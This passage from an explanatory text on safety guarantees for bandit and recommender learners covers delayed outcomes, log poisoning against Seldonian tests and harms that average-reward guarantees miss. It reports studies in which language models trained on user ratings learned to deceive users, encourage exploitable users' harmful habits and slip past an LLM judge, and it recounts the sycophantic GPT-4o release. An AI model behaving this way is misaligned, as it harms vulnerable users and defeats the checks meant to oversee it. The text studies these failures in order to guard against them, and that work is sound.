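The safety checks for bandits assume that each action's result is available before the next decision. In practice, a customer may opt out a week after the notification that annoyed her. If 1,000 customers a day receive a notification that makes half of them opt out a week later, 7,000 customers will have received it before the first opt-out appears.

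A learner can remain safe when outcomes arrive with known delays if it treats missing outcomes as unknown. Until an outcome arrives, the learner uses a pessimistic estimate of the action's harm, based only on completed cases. This slows exploration, but the safety check still works. Recording "no opt-out yet" as zero harm is a mistake because it makes the newest actions look the safest.

This repair requires a known maximum delay. Suppose the company waits a week, but half of the opt-outs happen later. The notification's measured cost is then 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a limit of 0.3, the learner will eventually certify the notification as safe, and collecting more one-week results won't correct the error.

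An action can also change how a user responds to later ones, which researchers call carry-over. Garcelon and colleagues address this problem in reinforcement learning. A conservative bandit keeps no record of a user's state, so it may overestimate its margin above the reward floor. Suppose the old page, its default arm, normally earns 0.5 per round but only 0.4 from users tired of the learner's experiments. With a floor of 0.45, the learner counts each default round as adding 0.05 to its margin when the round actually subtracts 0.05, so falling back on the default arm makes the shortfall worse.

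One fix is to model the user's history as a state, as in reinforcement learning. This requires a complete enough record and an environment that can recover. Another fix is to wait between actions until their effects have faded, which requires knowing how long that takes.

An operator can also assign each user to one policy for the whole study and compare total results. If the study lasts long enough, this captures carry-over within a policy without requiring a model of it. The sample size is then the number of users instead of the number of visits, so 10,000 visits at 100 per user provide only 100 independent cases.

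### False records

A few false records can make a safety test approve an unsafe page. Suppose Zonlex's candidate page B has a true click rate of 0.02, below the floor of 0.03, and the old policy showed it with probability 0.1. Each click on B then has a weight of 10, so in a log of 10,000 visits it adds 0.001 to the estimate. With the normal approximation, 21 fabricated clicks, about 0.2% of the log, are enough for B to pass.

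An honest logging mistake can do more damage. If the log lists a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 for a single click on B, the click's weight rises to 1,000 and it adds 0.1 to the estimate, which is five times B's true click rate.

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) studies the worst case, in which an attacker who knows both the old and new policies adds false episodes to the log. The best attack is to add copies of one invented episode with the largest possible weight and reward. In tests on a small grid problem and a simulation of diabetes treatment, each with 1,500 real episodes, the new policy was worse than the old one.

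With ordinary importance weights and Hoeffding's inequality, the new policy passed after they added 49 false episodes, or 3.2% of the total. This number follows from the formula for the bound. If weighted rewards range from 0 to $b$, the margin with $N$ episodes is $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. Each false episode raises the average by about $b/N$. When $b$ is very large, real rewards and the floor hardly matter, so the attacker needs about

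$$k=\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

false episodes. With $N$ = 1,549 and δ = 0.05, this is 48.2, which rounds up to 49. The number grows only with the square root of the log's size. With 150,000 real episodes, an attacker would need about 475 false ones, or 0.3% of the total. A larger log is therefore easier to corrupt in proportion to its size.

Self-normalised weights were even more fragile, because one false episode was enough to corrupt the estimate. Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, so the margin is small. But if one record has an enormous weight, the estimate is almost entirely that record's reward.

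Their defence, Panacea, caps the weights. The operator chooses how much false episodes may raise the lower bound and supplies an upper limit on the number of false episodes, and Panacea computes the cap from these numbers. For example, if up to 49 false episodes may raise the bound by at most 0.1, the formula for ordinary weights gives a cap of about 3.1. To keep the original failure probability with ordinary weights, the operator must also raise the floor by 0.1.

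With this setting, the worse policy never passed the test in either problem when the researchers added up to about 150 false episodes and gave Panacea the correct number each time. In the diabetes simulation, with self-normalised weights and a permitted increase of 0.01, defeating the test took 65 false episodes instead of one. The cap also reduces the weights of real episodes, so good policies are less likely to pass. If the operator underestimates the number of false episodes, the guarantee no longer applies.

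### Which failures an operator can detect

Some broken assumptions can be detected while the system runs. For example, a permanent control group can reveal that the baseline has changed. If the baseline rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 150 control visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 5% of visitors in the control group, this takes about 3,000 visits, during which the learner uses the wrong floor. Monitoring can detect only changes that have already happened, so it cannot rule out a sudden change after a release.

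The wrong linear model is also easy to detect if someone compares its predictions with the results for mixed readers. The model predicted about 386 clicks from 1,000 of these readers, but the page received about 100. This error would be much less visible in the overall click rate, because the predictions for the other 20,000 readers were accurate.

The operator can detect carry-over by comparing two groups on the old page, one with earlier exposure to the learner and one without. In the example, the exposed group earns 0.4 and the unexposed group earns 0.5. The operator must choose both groups at random, because users who stay after many experiments may differ from those who leave.

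An ordinary A/B test cannot detect interference, but a test that varies the share of users on the new page between markets can. In the shop example, the purchase rate on the old page is 0.47 when 10% of visitors get the new page and 0.38 when half do. Without interference, the two rates would be the same.

No test on the log alone can detect the hospital's confounder. Another hospital, where severity plays no role, would produce an identical log if its doctors treated half of their patients at random and patients recovered at a rate of 0.58 with treatment and 0.70 without it. At that hospital, never treating anyone really is the better policy. Telling the two hospitals apart requires new information, such as severity records or a randomized trial.

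False records can be almost as hard to find. The 21 fabricated clicks raise the average importance weight from 1 to 1.02, an increase smaller than its standard error of 0.03. Ozisik and Thomas note that an operator who doesn't know how the environment works can't reliably tell a false episode from a rare real one. Checking the clicks against a separate source, such as payment records, may help.

| Broken assumption | Detectable while the system runs? | What the operator needs |
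|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Yes, after a delay | A permanent random control group |
| Correct reward model | Yes, for groups with enough data | Predictions and outcomes for each group |
| No carry-over | Yes, once the effect appears | Random groups with different histories |
| No interference | Only if treatment shares vary | Separate markets with different shares |
| Known maximum delay | Not until the late harm arrives | Follow-up beyond the usual period |
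| No hidden causes | Not from the log alone | The missing information or randomized decisions |
| Genuine records | Often not | An independent source to compare them with |

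## Harms that a satisfied guarantee does not count

If none of the failures in the previous section occurs, then conditions stay fixed, the reward model is correct, the records are genuine, and the guarantee limits the quantity it covers, with the stated probability. But that quantity may be an average that hides a few badly treated users, or it may omit the harm altogether. The learner may also improve the quantity by changing what users want, and the quantity may include a permanent injury as a loss that later gains can offset.

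### A few users who bear all the harm

A limit on average loss can let one small group bear all of it, as in the first section's example with groups A and B. If every user yields the same reward under the baseline and a new policy earns nothing from 2% of them, total reward is still 98% of the baseline's, which is within a 10% limit. If the new policy also earns 5% more from the other users, the total rises to 102.9%, and the policy can pass a release test that permits no average loss. Collecting more data or choosing a smaller δ doesn't help the 2%, because the average really is above the baseline.

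A learner may even gain reward by treating a few users badly, if it can tell who they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters that already had safety training, and repeated a four-step cycle:

1. The model talks with simulated users, played by other language models.
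2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down".
4. They train the model to make replies of the first kind more likely and replies of the second kind less likely.

The conversations covered therapy, ticket bookings, advice about risky habits, and politics. When every simulated user gave high ratings to harmful replies, the model learned to produce such replies within a few cycles. It encouraged users' addictions and told people that failed bookings had succeeded.

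In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users exploitable, meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging habits such as gambling or theft. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised the exploitable users from notes about their character, such as a tendency to trust the chatbot too much.

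The model also learned the harmful behaviour when the notes were less revealing. It learned even faster in a version where exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how many users are exploitable.

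The experiments used no real users and took place in settings designed so that harmful replies could earn better ratings. They therefore show that models trained this way can learn to find and target exploitable users, but not how many such users a real service has. The same harmful behaviours appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models companies deploy in 2026.

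In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with the chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left personal value judgements or decisions to the chatbot. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

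In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption that some real users reward replies that may harm them. But the study mostly measures the potential for harm and doesn't show that the model had learned to target anyone. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the models changed, the users changed, or different users chose to give ratings.

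### A separate floor for each group

An operator can respond to the 98% example by giving each group of users its own floor, as the Seldonian algorithms allow, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose each user either clicks or doesn't, a new policy earns 0.5 from every group, and the floor is 0.45. The operator tests the policy on live users, accepts a 5% failure probability in each group, and wants an 80% chance that a good policy passes every test.

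With $G$ independent groups of equal size, the policy has to pass each test with probability $0.8^{1/G}$. Under the normal approximation, the number of users needed from each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+z)^2\sigma^2}{g^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one user's reward (0.5), $g$ is the gap between the policy and the floor (0.05), and $z$ is the number of standard errors that gives the required chance of passing.

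| Groups | Required chance of passing each test | Users per group | Users in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 618 | 618 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 1,338 | 13,400 |
| 100 | 99.78% | 2,015 | 201,000 |
| 1,024 | 99.98% | 2,665 | 2.7 million |

The total grows slightly faster than the number of groups, which doubles with each yes-or-no trait, so ten traits produce 1,024 groups. Unequal group sizes raise the total further, because the smallest group takes longest to supply enough people. A group with 2% of users supplies 618 people only after about 31,000 have visited.

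In a conservative bandit, each group would need its own exploration budget. If the learner also estimates rewards separately for each group, ten groups need about ten times as many default rounds, or about 115,000 instead of 11,500 in the earlier worked example. A shared reward model can reduce the number of experiments, but one group's unused budget still can't offset another group's losses.

The operator also has to choose the right groups. Suppose she sets a floor for each age group, and the new policy earns nothing from 2% of the people in each one. Every group still gets 98% of its usual reward, so all the tests pass. A language model can treat users differently based on anything they reveal in conversation, which may be far more detailed than the operator's categories.

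A floor on the reward of the worst-off 2% of users avoids naming any groups, but it requires a reward that reflects how well the policy treated each person, and clicks from a single visit don't. If every visitor clicks with probability 0.5, about half produce a reward of zero on a single visit, whether or not the policy treats them fairly. The operator would need many visits from each user to distinguish poor treatment from chance.

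Even perfectly chosen groups wouldn't have solved the problem in the therapy experiment, because the exploitable users gave higher ratings to the replies that harmed them. The harmful model would have met a floor on those users' ratings.

### Approval as a measure of benefit

A guarantee on clicks or approval does not limit harms that leave those measures unchanged or raise them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. In April 2025, the company released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. This version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

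OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

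The update then went through the usual review. It generally did well on offline tests, including tests of its behaviour, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI already had research projects on related problems. The company chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

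The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

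This case shows a limit of vetting updates by metrics. No formal guarantee was in force, so none failed, but a formal test of the same metrics would have had the same limit. If the users in the A/B test really did prefer the new version, more data would only have made their approval more certain, and a lower confidence bound on it would eventually have passed.

Rare harms may barely affect the metric. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of ordinary conversations and 10% of harmful ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. The harmful conversations raise the overall thumbs-up rate from 5% to 5.005%. An operator would be unlikely to notice this change, and if she did, it would count in favour of the update.

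OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block releases over problems with behaviour, even if the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. A tester's judgement can therefore stop an update that scores well on the metrics. This judgement has no known failure probability, but testers can notice harms that nobody has yet learned to measure.

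Once a company can measure a harm, it can limit it separately, as constrained bandits do. But training then favours harms that the new measure misses. Williams and colleagues saw this when they used another language model as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to recognise this as harmful, even though the researchers had told it to look for hidden errors.

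Adding standard safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. A model that encouraged some users to steal could therefore have passed a release test based on those benchmarks.

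Another option is to rely less on users' own ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it uses predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples.

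This probably makes targeting harder. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses. But the goal is still engagement. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and one raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. Nie and colleagues also evaluate safety, but a rise in engagement doesn't by itself show whether people benefit from the extra conversation or have trouble stopping.

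### Users whose preferences change

A learner can also raise its reward by changing what users want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about systems that choose posts, videos or products for people. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A system that maximizes engagement over a long period therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The standard measure of reward doesn't penalize this, because it values each item by the user's tastes at the time.

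Carroll and colleagues describe a user's tastes in round $t$ by a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item by a vector $x_t$. The item's value to the user is $x_t^\top u_t$. To detect a suspicious change, they also value the item by a set of reference tastes $u_t^{\text{ref}}$ and add up the differences:

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{ref}}\right].$$

Suppose tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item is worth the cosine of the angle between them. A system turns a user's tastes by 90 degrees and then shows her items that match her new tastes exactly. Each item is worth 1 by her new tastes and 0 by her old ones. After ten such items, $D$ is 10, but a conservative constraint would count only the ten units of reward.

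The researchers want companies to estimate these shifts before release. They train a neural network on the lists past users saw and the items those users chose, to infer people's tastes and predict how these will change. They then run the new system on simulated users. The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because nobody can observe tastes directly.

The idea was tested on simulated users whose true tastes were known. These users could adopt tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy, and users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, which made them easier to engage. One recommender system maximized immediate engagement, and another maximized engagement over the whole interaction. A third also optimized over the whole interaction, but its objective gave equal weight to current engagement and to the items' value as judged by the user's initial tastes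 and by the tastes she would have developed if items had been recommended at random.

| System | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with reference tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

If the short-term system were the baseline, a release test on engagement would approve the long-term one, which scores 31% higher. Yet judged by users' initial tastes, the long-term system's recommendations have slightly negative value. The third system reaches 92% of the baseline's engagement, so it would also pass a test that allows a 10% drop. But if the company had already deployed the ordinary long-term system, the same test would block the third one, which gets only 70% as much engagement. A floor based on an existing system can therefore preserve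 the manipulation that raised that system's engagement.

These results used the artificial users' true tastes. When Carroll and colleagues had to estimate tastes from choices, they ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the worse one. For long-term systems trained on simulated users, the true sum of the three values was 3.36 without reference tastes (estimated as 7.17) and 15.52 with them (estimated as 15.15). A release test would need a bound on this error, and the method doesn't supply one.

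Choosing the reference is harder still. If the reference is users' initial tastes, every change counts as suspicious, including changes that people make for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude" and don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see all the available content and decide freely what to like. No such people exist, so they approximate them with random recommendations.

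But random recommendations also influence people. If 80% of a site's videos are about celebrities, a user who sees random videos sees mostly celebrities, and her tastes may change as a result. The random reference can also penalize a beneficial change. Suppose a beginner learns to cook from a well-chosen series of recipes and comes to enjoy difficult ones. Her initial tastes place little value on difficult recipes, and random recommendations might never have led her to enjoy them. Both references would then penalize the system for a change that helped her.

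In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether this or any other proposed remedy was sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. Their experiments also weaken the case for simply making learners short-sighted, because their language models learned to manipulate users in conversations of one or two turns. The short-term system in the table above also shifts tastes, though less than the long-term one.

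Sharma and colleagues instead judge influence by whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether her judgements and actions fit her own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. By this standard, a change in behaviour isn't harmful in itself. They found that some users had sent messages the chatbot wrote for them and later regretted it, which is one sign that an action didn't fit the person's values. But regret comes too late for a check before the action, and someone whose values have changed along with her behaviour may never feel it.

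### Losses that later gains can't repair

In a running total of reward, later successes can offset a death once the operator assigns the death a numerical loss, even though they do nothing for the person who died. Suppose the operator counts a death as a loss of 1,000 clicks. An action that earns 0.6 clicks per user but kills one user in 10,000 then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the baseline also earns 0.5, the conservative constraint permits this action in every round. Over a million rounds, the action would kill about 100 people.

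A much higher penalty rules out this action but can also delay or prevent exploration. Conservative UCB can explore because an untried arm's reward is known to be at least zero. If that reward could be as low as −1,000, a learner that accumulates 0.05 of slack per default round would need about 20,000 such rounds before its first experiment. If the possible loss has no limit, the learner can never accumulate enough slack to try anything new.

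Liaw and Plaut study how a learner can still make progress in this situation. In each round, the learner receives an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes the case. It can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or act by following an existing policy. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

The learner can't find out whether an action is catastrophic without trying it, so without further assumptions it could only guess. Liaw and Plaut therefore assume that similar cases have similar results, with the expected reward from acting changing by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. They also assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar case, which they place at the origin. A case at distance $d$ from the origin then has an expected reward above $-Ld$, so the worst possible loss grows with unfamiliarity.

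Two results show why the learner needs caution and what caution can't achieve. In the first, the inputs' average distance from the origin can be infinite. For some rewards, any learner that always acts in the first round then has infinite expected regret. This includes standard bandit algorithms, which begin by trying every arm.

The second result concerns a run of $T$ rounds in which every input lies at distance $T$. Suppose $T$ = 10,000 and $L$ = 1. Acting might earn 1 in every round or lose 9,999 in every round, and the learner can't tell which without trying. It may miss a total reward of 10,000 if it never acts, but acting even once to find out may lose almost as much. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that its average regret per round shrinks to zero in this case.

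Their own algorithm acts only where the possible loss is limited:

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius $\ln T$ and divides it into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
2. If an input lies outside these cubes, it abstains.
3. If an input lies in a cube, it computes an upper bound on the reward from acting there, using the average of past results plus a margin for noise and for differences within the cube.
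4. If the upper bound is below zero, it abstains in that cube from then on. Otherwise, it acts and records the result.

Inside the trusted region, this learner is optimistic and stops acting only after seeing evidence of harm. Suppose there is one feature, $L$ = 1, $T$ = 10,000 and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If acting in some cube loses 3 on average, and the observed average matches, the learner acts there nine times before it stops. If the average loss is 9, it stops after one attempt. No single action in the region can have an expected loss above about 9.3. This cap depends on the smoothness assumption but, unlike a confidence bound, has no failure probability.

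The radius depends only on $T$, so the operator has to check whether the largest possible loss is tolerable. With $L$ = 100, the same region could contain actions with an expected loss of more than 900. If a loss of that size means a death, the radius of $\ln T$ is too large. A smaller radius excludes such actions but makes the learner abstain more often. The region also grows with the length of the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error counts as irreparable in their model only for a fixed $T$, since a long enough run makes any given loss small by comparison.

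They prove that expected regret is at most of order

$$T\left[\frac{(L+\sigma^2)(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+p\right],$$

where σ measures the noise and $p$ is the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ from the origin. The first term covers learning inside the region, and the second covers rewards that the learner misses by abstaining outside it. If the probability of a distance above $d$ is $e^{-d}$, the learner expects about one such input in the whole run. If it is $1/d$, about 11% of inputs fall outside the region in a run of 10,000 rounds.

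For any fixed distribution of inputs, average regret per round approaches zero, but this can take an extremely long time. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$. With one feature and $L+\sigma^2 = 1$, and ignoring constants and the second term, the regret bound falls below $T$ only after about 25 million rounds. With ten features, this takes about $10^{390}$ rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem offers little assurance when inputs have more than a few features.

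The learner must also know $L$, the noise level and the length of the run, although a standard method can remove the need to know the length. Inputs must come independently from a fixed distribution. Most importantly, abstaining must be safe. This is reasonable for an optional recommendation, but a doctor who withholds treatment in an emergency may cause the patient's death. In such cases, someone else needs to take over the decision, as the doctors do when a policy returns "DEFER", but Liaw and Plaut developed their method for situations where no such person is available.

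Abstaining from unfamiliar cases doesn't protect a minority of users in familiar ones. Suppose 98% of the people in one cube gain 1 when the learner acts, the other 2% lose 40, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups. The average reward is 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18, which is above zero, so more data will only confirm that the learner should keep acting.
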